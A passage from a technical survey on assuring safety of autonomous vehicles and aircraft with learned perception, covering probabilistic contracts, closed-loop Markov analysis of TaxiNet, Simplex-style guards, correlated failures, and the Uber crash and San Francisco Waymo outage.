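The sensor specifications matter even more, because the analysis treats them as certain. If the drone's sensors broke their specified limits in one in 100 of the scenes covered by proof, the upper limit on the failure rate could rise from 0.19% to 0.72%. A manufacturer's specification also covers only certain operating conditions, and may rest on tests that a distribution shift could invalidate.

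Neither case study tests a real camera network. Vin and colleagues simulate the brake's camera by adding a small random error to the true distance, so the results provide no evidence about unusual vehicles or misleading images. The brake's contract covers speeds only up to 5.4 metres per second (about 19 km/h) and assumes that the car in front never slows down faster than a fixed limit. If that car hits a lorry and stops at once, the assumption fails and the contract counts as satisfied, even if the car behind crashes into it. Vin and colleagues describe both case studies as simplified and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

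The bounds also allow far more failures than safety-critical systems can tolerate. A bound of 94.59% allows a failure in one of every 18 simulated runs, and 99.81% allows one in about 530. Even if each drone run represented a full hour of flight, the 99.81% bound would allow a failure rate almost two million times aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Establishing a bound at that target by the same method would take one computer about 1,700 years with the proofs and 3,600 years without them.

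### Other ways to put probability into a contract

ScenicProver attaches a probability to the whole contract, averaged over all the runs of a system. Hampus and Nyberg instead require the probability to hold separately for every sequence of inputs that satisfies the assumption. Their example is a power supply with these requirements:

- The main source fails within the first 6 hours with a probability of at most 30%.
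- If the main source fails after at least 3 hours, the backup supplies power for the next 2 hours with a probability of at least 80%.
- The system as a whole supplies power without a break for the first 7 hours with a probability of more than 45%.

In the worst case, the 30% are all failures too early for the backup to help. In the other 70%, the main source lasts at least 6 hours, and the backup can cover the rest with a probability of at least 80%. So the system succeeds with a probability of at least 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, whereas the subtraction rule would give only 50%. Multiplication is valid here because the backup must reach 80% whenever the main source fails after lasting at least 3 hours. Hampus and Nyberg automate such checks by turning the contracts into linear inequalities and searching for probabilities that satisfy the component contracts but violate the system contract. If there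 are none, the component contracts guarantee the system contract.

This type of contract also solves the problem of neighbouring components, because changing how often each input occurs can't break it. But it is hard to apply to a trained network. As with a failure rate claimed for every distribution, the network could meet a 99.9% requirement on every image only by never failing. Engineers could describe the input less precisely, for example as "a van 30 metres away in rain". A probability of 99.9% would then make sense, but it would again depend on which vans and what kind of rain the car encounters.

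A contract can also include the input distribution. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) lets a contract state whether an input behaves randomly or may take any permitted value. For the car, electrical noise in a sensor could be treated as random, while the obstacle's position could be anything in a given range. The supplier of the neighbouring component can then see what the contract assumes about frequencies. Specifying a distribution is practical for sensor noise, but nobody can write one down for camera images.

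Hampus and Nyberg's *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* adds formal rules for deriving a system contract from component contracts, with an emergency brake as its example. Vin and colleagues consider this paper and *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025) similar to their own theory. However, they say both papers are mainly concerned with abstract theory, not with how to verify that a component meets its contract.

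Hampus and Nyberg's 2024 method also excludes components that influence each other in a cycle, as a vehicle's camera network and braking software do.

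## Verifying a whole control loop that contains learned perception

A vehicle's steering affects which images its perception network receives next, so the network and the controller form a control loop. A test on stored images measures only the network's error rate per image, but the risk per journey also depends on how the loop responds to each error.

### Errors per image and risk per journey

At 10 images a second, a network processes 36,000 images an hour. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, it makes 3.6 errors an hour on average. Most of these may do no harm, because a single wrong image affects the steering for only a tenth of a second and the next image usually corrects it. Vehicles move smoothly, so an analysis of the whole system can tolerate occasional misclassifications, as Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based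 Perception*.

Suppose five wrong images in a row cause a crash. If errors are independent, the probability that any given five images are all wrong is 10⁻²⁰, so the vehicle crashes about once in 3 × 10¹⁵ hours. Now suppose errors cluster, so that after each wrong image there is a 90% chance that the next is also wrong. The network still gets one image in 10,000 wrong, but its errors now come in runs that average ten images. About 0.36 runs begin each hour, and two-thirds of them last at least five images, so the vehicle crashes about once every four hours.

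Engineers can avoid this problem by counting failures per approach in test drives, as with the braking car, but they would have to repeat the drives whenever the controller changes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate the risk of a journey from a network's errors on stored images.

### A table in place of the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, study TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The method works as follows:

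1. Divide the possible positions and headings into a small number of states. For heading there are three: left, straight and right, with the limits at about 12 degrees on each side.
2. Run the network on 11,108 images for which the true state is known, and count how often each true state leads to each estimate.
3. Convert the counts into probabilities. The resulting table replaces both the camera and the network.
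4. Join the table to a model of the controller, which turns each estimate into a steering command, and a model of the aircraft, which turns a state and a command into the next state. The result is a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities.
5. Give the chain to a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a chosen state from the model's equations instead of by simulation. Păsăreanu and colleagues use one called PRISM.

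The probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step is the sum of P(estimate y | state s) over all estimates y for which the controller's command takes the aircraft from s to s′.

These are the probabilities for heading:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
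| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet recognises a left turn almost every time but a right turn only about half the time. An overall accuracy of 70% would not show this difference, which matters because the controller has to bring the aircraft back from either side.

The table's size depends on the number of states, not the size of the network, so the method avoids having to prove anything about millions of weights. Because the table lists each true state separately, engineers can also change the controller without collecting new images. A new controller changes how often the aircraft reaches each state, and the model checker calculates the effect of that change.

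The entries are still estimates from a sample. TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but by the rule of three the true probability could be as high as 0.14%. In a model that uses the observed zero, this mistake can never happen. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also use a tool that computes a confidence interval for the final result from the counts.

### A two-state example

Suppose an aircraft starts in the centre of the taxiway, and the network estimates whether it is in the centre or at the edge. The estimate is wrong in 10% of images. In the centre, a correct estimate keeps the aircraft there, and a wrong one makes the controller steer it to the edge. At the edge, a correct estimate brings it back to the centre, and a wrong one sends it off the taxiway.

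| After | Centre | Edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| 3 steps | 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.019 |

Repeating the calculation gives a 16% probability of leaving the taxiway within 20 steps. If the error rate rises fourfold, from 10% to 40%, the probability of leaving within two steps rises sixteenfold, from 1% to 16%, because it takes two errors in a row to leave.

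### Separate tables for bright and dark

A shift in lighting can change every entry in the table. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and builds a table for each. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones.

The network's errors on dark images were mostly in the same direction. When the aircraft was in the centre and heading straight, the network classified 621 dark images as "centre, heading left" and only 499 correctly. For bright images, the counts were 44 and 964. A controller that repeatedly receives the same wrong heading will keep steering the aircraft to the same side.

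Watson and colleagues divided position into five bands and heading into three, giving 15 states. They calculated the probability of exceeding the 8-metre or 35-degree limit during two periods of 20 steps each. In every column of the table below, the aircraft starts as described with at least 90% probability, and otherwise in the worst possible state.

| Lighting | Starts in the centre, heading straight | Starts within 4.8 metres of the line, any heading | Starts far to the right, any heading |
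|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| One pooled table | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

From a centred start, heading errors are about five times as common in the dark as in bright light, but the risk of breaking a limit is 18 times as high. The last row uses one table for all the images, as the 2023 study did. Its 30.7% figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark.

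These results are for a simplified model, and Watson and colleagues advise readers to take the high probabilities "with a grain of salt". The comparison between bright and dark is more informative than any single number.

### Lighting that changes in any order

To combine two periods, Watson and colleagues first calculate where the aircraft may be after the first. In the two-state example, two bright steps leave the aircraft in the centre with probability 0.90, at the edge with 0.09 and off the taxiway with 0.01. If the network is wrong in 40% of dark images, two dark steps then take the aircraft off the taxiway with probability 0.16 from the centre and 0.40 from the edge. The total risk is 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.16 + 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.19.

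Operators rarely know the order of conditions in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the aircraft's starting position that every kind of period preserves. In the two-state example, "at the edge with a probability of at most 32%" is such a condition. If it holds at the start of a two-step period, bright or dark, the aircraft leaves the taxiway with a probability of at most 24%, and if it stays on, the condition holds again at the end. After k periods in any order, the risk is therefore at most

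1 − (1 − 0.24)ᵏ.

The condition found for TaxiNet limits the risk to 30.6% per 20-step period. The bound rises to 52% over two periods and 97% over ten, so it is valid but of little practical use. In bright light alone, suitable starting positions limit the risk to 1% per period, or 9.6% over ten.

The method gave more useful results for a simulated model racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser. The conditions are the segments of the track. The calculated bound on risk is zero for any number of straight segments. Adding right turns raises the bound to 13% per segment, and adding left turns raises it to 74%. A designer could allow the car only on clockwise tracks until its left turns improve.

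The bound covers any order of the listed conditions, but it assumes the lighting stays the same for a whole period. An aircraft that passes through the shadows of several buildings may go from bright to dark and back within 20 steps. Engineers could use shorter periods, but the bound would then have to cover more of them. Neither table includes dusk, which could be worse than the conditions they cover if the sun shines straight into the camera. Watson and colleagues leave such gradual changes to future work.

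### How much error each position allows

Hsieh and colleagues use the controller, rather than the network's error rate, to calculate how wrong an estimate can be in each part of the state space before it endangers the vehicle. For the braking car, an overestimate has no effect 60 metres from the obstacle, because the software wouldn't brake there anyway. At 25 metres, an overestimate of more than 2 metres prevents the car from stopping in time.

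They applied the method to a simulated electric car that keeps its lane with a camera network:

1. Divide the car's positions and headings into cells, with up to 160 cells in the finest version.
2. Collect at least 300 simulated images per cell, and fit a linear formula that predicts the network's estimate from the true values. This captures any regular bias.
3. For each cell, find the largest distance from the predicted estimate at which the controller still keeps the car's tracking error from growing in the next step. The tracking error combines the car's distance from the middle of the lane with its heading error.
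4. Use a program-analysis tool to check the controller's code together with these limits.
5. Measure how many of the network's actual estimates fall within the limits.

In the finest version, more than 90% of estimates fell within the limits in several cells, but almost none did in others, especially near the middle of the lane. When the car is perfectly centred, even a tiny estimation error increases its tracking error, so the permitted distance shrinks to zero. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less serious because the car is safest there. A less strict requirement would allow more error.

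If an estimate falls outside the limits, the proof does not cover that moment, although the car may still be safe. At 10 images a second, if 90% of estimates fall within the limits, an average of one estimate per second falls outside the proof. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating this percentage as a probability of safety, because their test images were spread evenly over positions and environments.

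A shift in the images leaves the proof valid but can change the share of estimates within the limits. That share rose when the tests used only two-lane roads instead of a mix of two, four and six lanes. It could also fall in a new environment, and engineers would need labelled images from that environment to measure it.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, go further and leave out the network's data altogether. They assume that its estimates could be anything and calculate which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. The result is the weakest assumption, which rules out only sequences that could lead to a failure.

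The simplest TaxiNet model divides position into three bands and heading into three, so the network can give nine different estimates. The program combines the controller, the aircraft and the safety limits, finds every route to a failure, and works backwards to the estimates that made that failure unavoidable. The joint model of controller and aircraft has 99 states, but the resulting assumption about the network's estimates has only seven.

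The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. Three of the nine estimates make the controller go straight, so the aircraft stays safe however long the network keeps giving them, even though two of them are wrong. If a wrong estimate causes a right turn, the aircraft moves into the right-hand band and points towards the edge. The next estimate must then cause a left turn, or the aircraft breaks a limit. In this model, two bad estimates in a row can therefore cause a failure, but a single one cannot.

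The same analysis produces requirements for individual images. If the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading right, three of the nine estimates are acceptable because all three cause a left turn. This requirement is weaker than requiring the correct estimate, and engineers can test a network against it. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner already uses such results to help write requirements for the network.

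Engineers can also run the assumption as a monitor that stops the aircraft when a forbidden sequence begins. PRISM confirmed that the model with this monitor never breaks the safety limits. The probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, but more slowly for a more accurate network. A shift in lighting therefore doesn't affect the safety proof, but it can make the monitor stop the aircraft too often for the system to be useful.

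The monitor receives only the estimates, not the aircraft's true position. It can still guarantee safety because the model aircraft starts at a known point and follows every command exactly, so the commands determine where it is. The guarantee holds however the images change, but it can fail if the aircraft moves differently from its model, as it would in a strong crosswind or on a slippery taxiway.

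### Checking the table against new data

Before using a system at another airport, engineers need to know whether its old table still applies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines this check with the safety calculation.

They replace each probability in the table with a confidence interval, and the model checker then uses the worst values in those intervals. Suppose the 10% error rate in the two-state example comes from ten errors in 100 images for each state. The 95% confidence interval is then 4.9% to 17.6%. With an error rate of 17.6% in both states, the risk over 20 steps is 41%, compared with 16% for the point estimate. More images would narrow the interval and lower the bound on the risk.

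Peper and colleagues collect fresh labelled data from the new environment and calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to lie inside the old intervals. If the network again gets 10 of 100 images wrong, this probability is about 97% for that state. If the network gets 30 wrong, the probability is well under 1%, so the engineers should no longer rely on the old bound.

In a simulated test, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could measure only roughly. The old model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. In four test runs without a shift, the agent always succeeded and the overall fit was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a biased sensor, it succeeded between 2.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the fit rounded to 0.0000. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model. The test therefore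 shows that the method detects large shifts, but not whether it detects small ones.

These tests measure overall fit by the median over all states, which can hide a dangerous shift. If the network becomes unreliable only at the edge of the taxiway, most states still fit and the median barely changes. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little data give erratic results, and they state their formal guarantee for a more conservative version.

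The table as a whole fits only if every state does, so the probability that it fits can be lower than the lowest probability for any single state. The target-reaching model has 576 position cells. If each has an independent 99% chance of fitting, the chance that they all fit is only 0.3%.

The safety bound also depends heavily on how finely engineers divide the state space. In one comparison, cells with sides of 1 unit gave a guaranteed success rate of 3.6%, while cells half as wide gave 99.98% for the same system. Smaller cells need more data and computing time. In a second test, a simulated car climbed a hill using position estimates from camera images. The reported guarantees of 99.9% apply to starting points where the car is already moving fast towards the top.

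### What the tables leave out

All the methods that use measured error tables assume that the list of conditions is complete. A list with only bright and dark conditions omits snow on the centre line and reflections on a wet taxiway. Watson and colleagues' bound holds for any order of bright and dark periods, but it gives no limit if even one period is snowy. The unified framework can reveal a new condition if someone collects labelled data in it before the system goes into use.

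Each set of images must also be representative of its condition. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this requirement and assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. Even within a single state, the network's error rate can depend on the aircraft's position. Watson and colleagues' bands are 3.2 metres wide, so a new controller could keep the aircraft near the outer edge of a band, where the network may make more errors than the average in the table.

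Finally, the calculation assumes that errors depend only on the modelled state, so the Markov chain draws a new error at every step, regardless of any other cause that persists between steps. Suppose a dirty lens makes the network wrong throughout 10% of journeys, and it is always right on the others. The error rate is still 10%, but the aircraft in the two-state example leaves the taxiway within two steps on 10% of journeys, instead of the 1% calculated from the chain. Over 20 steps, the chain overestimates the risk, at 16% instead of 10%. If the lens is dirty on only one in 1,000 journeys, however, the chain gives a 20-step risk of about one in 53,000, while the true risk is one in 1,000.

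The same independence assumption affects a check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures. In the data, 82.1% of images passed. If failures are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.6%, but a dirty lens could make every new image fail.

Engineers can fix the model by adding "lens dirty" as a state, with its own error table. They would then need to know how often the lens gets dirty and how long it stays dirty, which they can learn only from recordings of whole journeys.

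## Conventional software that checks a learned component

The monitor for TaxiNet could keep the model aircraft safe even if the network's estimates were wrong. A guard applies the same idea more widely. It is a separate component that checks another component's actions during operation and overrides unsafe ones. If engineers can verify the guard as conventional software, they may not need a failure rate for the learned component.

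### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design of this kind, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the older control laws of the Boeing 747. A Simplex system has these parts:

- An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system in normal operation.
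- A verified backup does much less, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting states. For a car, the backup could simply brake as hard as possible.
- A verified switch checks the state at regular intervals and hands control to the backup before the system leaves that set.

The switch has to act while the backup can still prevent a collision. If a car is 15 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second, full braking can't stop it in time. At each check, the switch must therefore determine whether the backup could still prevent a collision if the untrusted controller behaved in the worst possible way until the next check.

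### When the switch must act

Suppose a neural network controls the car's speed, and a radar with conventional software measures the distance to a standing obstacle. The switch checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. The car travels at v = 20 metres per second.

1. If the switch leaves the network in control, up to t = 0.4 seconds pass before the brakes can act. In the worst case, the car accelerates throughout at its maximum of a = 3 metres per second every second. It covers vt + at²/2 = 8.24 metres and reaches v + at = 21.2 metres per second.
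2. The brakes then slow the car by b = 8 metres per second every second, so it needs another 21.2² / (2 × 8) = 28.09 metres to stop.
3. The radar may overstate the distance by up to e = 0.5 metres.

The switch can leave the network in control only if

measured distance ≥ vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) + e.

The right-hand side is 12.6 metres at 10 metres per second, 36.8 metres at 20 metres per second, and 73.6 metres at 30 metres per second.

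If the condition holds at one check, the car can wait until the next check to brake and still stop in time. At the next check, either the condition holds again or the switch brakes the car. A car that starts far enough from the obstacle therefore never hits it, whatever the network does.

The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy, so neither retraining nor a shift in the camera images can invalidate it. As with the TaxiNet monitor, a shift can only change how often the system intervenes.

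The assumptions about the radar, the brakes and the obstacle remain. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, it would need about 121 metres instead of 36.8. A box that falls from a lorry 15 metres ahead breaks the assumption that the car starts with enough distance. Engineers still need evidence about how often these assumptions fail, but measuring the grip of a road is much easier than describing every camera image.

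### Guards that depend on perception

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish systems by whether their guards use machine learning. An assured guard uses no machine learning, either to perceive its surroundings or to choose an action. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted volume of airspace, called a geofence. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A list of permitted tools is a similar guard for a language-model agent. Engineers can also change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track.

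In city traffic, a car's guard usually relies on learned perception to locate other people. Engineers can verify the guard's calculations, but if the perception system misses a pedestrian, the guard checks the planned movement without accounting for her. Bloomfield and Rushby call such guards unassured. They apply this criticism to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for safe driving, because its checks rely on the same information about the surroundings as the system being checked.

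A radar-operated emergency brake does not rely on learned perception, but it covers few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes of human-driven cars into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

They suggest a compromise modelled on nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a strongly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, a learned guard with its own perception could intervene early and gently, backed by a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the main system detects a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The learned guard detects only an unidentified obstacle and changes lanes, so the emergency brake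 does not have to act. Only the emergency brake provides strong assurance, and only for the hazards it can detect.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as a radar brake for dense traffic and, for highways, longer-range cameras without machine learning. A detector would identify the conditions and select the guard. The National Academies warn that a detector of operating conditions will make its own errors if it uses learned perception.

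### What the Uber car's software received

A guard may have to work with information like that available in the 2018 Uber collision in Arizona. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second) when its sensors first detected the pedestrian roughly 100 metres away. At that speed, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set, stops in about 28 metres.

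The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that the software predicted an object's movement partly from its type. The software also discarded the object's earlier positions whenever the type changed. The table combines Bloomfield and Rushby's list of classifications with the software's usual prediction for an object of each type in a traffic lane.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Usual prediction |
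|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Moves along the lane |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Moves along the lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Moves along the lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stays where it is |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves along the lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the road, but none of these predictions described that. Even a perfectly verified guard that used them would not have braked until she was almost in front of the car.

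A guard that reacted to anything in the car's path, whatever its type, would have avoided this error, but it might still have acted too late. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 1.4 seconds to cross the path of a 2-metre-wide car. In that time the car covers 28 metres, which leaves no room for delay. The guard could brake earlier if it were designed to allow for anyone near the road stepping out, but then it would brake for people just standing on the pavement.

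### The cost of false alarms

Uber's engineers had worried about needless braking, so when the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. At 20 metres per second, that delay adds 20 metres to the stopping distance. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

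The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which was switched off while Uber's system drove. The NTSB concluded that switching it off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo brake available during automated driving. It also changed its own software to keep an object's movement history when the software reclassified it, and allowed the software to brake fully to reduce the force of a collision.

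False alarms are a problem because emergencies are rare. Suppose an emergency occurs once every 100,000 kilometres, and a guard brakes for all of them but also brakes needlessly once every 1,000 kilometres. Then about 99% of its emergency stops are needless, and each could cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the main system must avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would trigger the guard, so a sensitive guard makes the car drive worse even when the guard doesn't intervene.

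Let H be the harm of a collision that braking would prevent and h the harm of a needless stop. Braking reduces the expected harm when the probability of a real hazard exceeds

h / (H + h).

If a collision is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the guard should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above about 1%. But the guard must then estimate that probability, and the estimate can be wrong after a distribution shift. The Simplex proof avoids this problem only because its switch brakes whenever safety is no longer certain, however many needless stops result.

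### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Some situations are hard for every system, so a guard may fail in the same cases as the component it checks. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby call it "simplistic" to argue that two parts that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million. That argument assumes the parts fail independently, which engineers may hope for if they can't assure the guard itself.

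Suppose one input in 5,000 is hard. Each of the two parts fails on half of the hard inputs and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. Even if the parts fail independently on any given hard input, both fail on a quarter of them, or one input in 20,000 overall. This is 5,000 times the rate of one in 100 million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

In general, let θ(x) be the probability that either part fails on an input of kind x. If nothing else links their failures, then

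P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x).

Multiplying the two parts' failure probabilities gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. A distribution shift can make joint failures much more common, because it often brings more hard inputs. If one input in 50 were hard, each part would fail once in 100 demands, and both would fail together once in 200 demands.

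In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, which called for reading simulated radar data and determining whether to launch an interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed about seven times in 10,000 on average, and six never failed. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if versions with the same failure rates had failed independently. Eight versions failed on two of the inputs. Some joint failures came from equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, and others came from apparently unrelated mistakes.

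Neural networks trained on similar data also misclassify many of the same inputs. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, the photograph collection mentioned earlier, from images that a network called ResNet-50 misclassified. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021), they report that DenseNet-121, which has a different design but was trained on the same ImageNet photographs, classified only about 2% of these images correctly.

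Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Comparing their answers would not have revealed those errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed. None of these experiments tested a car's guard, but they give little reason to assume that its errors are independent of those of the component it checks.

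Testing can't settle the question either. By the rule of three, showing that two parts fail together at most once in 100 million demands would take 300 million tests without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different perception systems are generally more reliable together than alone, but they see no feasible way to establish how much more reliable a particular combination is.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that when a guard may have no faults at all, multiplying the learned component's failure rate by the probability that the guard is faulty gives an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The system can fail only if the component fails and the guard is faulty, and hard inputs can't link these two events because whether the guard has faults doesn't depend on which input arrives. If the component fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% probability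 that the guard has any relevant fault, the system fails at most once in a million demands. If a distribution shift raises the component's failure rate to one in 100, the limit rises to one in 10,000. This argument might apply to a simple geofence guard, but it doesn't apply to a guard with learned perception, because its engineers already know that it makes mistakes.

### The San Francisco power outage

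A fallback that works for one car can fail when a whole fleet needs it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge in requests, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

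In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

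The city's records support the account of a backlog. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. A stopped Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents. One of them happened at about 2:20 pm at the substation fire, well before the surge in requests, so the backlog may not explain every stop. The city says it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the outage.

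Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold.

A calculation with invented figures shows how such a system can fail suddenly, in a way that a test on ordinary days would not reveal. Suppose 800 cars each request help once an hour, and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. About 13 requests arrive each minute, so no car waits long. During an outage, each car requests help after every ten minutes of driving. If all 800 kept driving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the staff can handle. The number of waiting cars therefore grows until only 400 are still driving, because 400 cars send exactly 40 requests a minute. The other 400 are stopped in the road, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer.

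Waymo has not published the figures needed for a real calculation. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars at a city hearing in March 2026. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure".

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests and can notify its cars that a region has lost power. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that cars with this information no longer need to ask staff about dark signals. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check that the cars used to request, so they rely more on their own perception at junctions without working lights.

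Vehicles in a fleet can share other causes of failure. Trock reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (July 2026) that robotaxis idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours.

### When stopping is not safe

The Simplex proof for the braking car treats a stationary car as safe. This assumption is reasonable for a train that halts on a protected track, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. Stopped cars can also block each other. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, staff may have to free particular robotaxis before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

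Engineers could also require that the car never block a junction or an emergency vehicle. Full braking would then no longer be an adequate backup. The backup would have to find a free space and steer into it, which requires knowing where people and vehicles are. In city traffic, this usually requires learned perception, which the guard was supposed to avoid relying on.

Moving out of the way can also be more dangerous than staying put. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then dragged her as it tried to pull over, because its software had not recognised that she was underneath.

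## The assurance case for the complete system

Guards, proofs and test results each support only part of the claim that a car is safe. An assurance case combines them into one argument. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence or a stated assumption. ScenicProver can generate such an argument automatically, but engineers usually write it by hand, and an assessor then looks for gaps.

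### A case for the braking car

Suppose the top claim is that a car travelling at 20 metres per second under automatic control hits a standing obstacle on at most 21 of 10,000 approaches. With invented figures, the case could look like this:

| Claim | Permitted failures in 10,000 approaches | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 metres | 10 | Tests: 3,000 approaches without a failure |
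| Controller: the software commands full braking in time if the estimate is within its margin | 0 | Proof |
| Brakes: the car slows by at least 8 metres per second every second on a dry road | 1 | Assumption: the manufacturer's specification |
| Operating conditions: automatic control is on only in daylight and on dry roads | 10 | Tests: sensors for rain and light made no mistake on the same 3,000 approaches |
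| Combination: the car stops in time whenever the four claims above hold | 0 | Proof |

The permitted failures add up to 21. Each test result has a confidence level of 95%, so both limits are correct with at least 90% confidence. The brake figure has no confidence level because the engineers took it from a document. If it is wrong, the top claim may be wrong too, and the calculation does not account for that risk.

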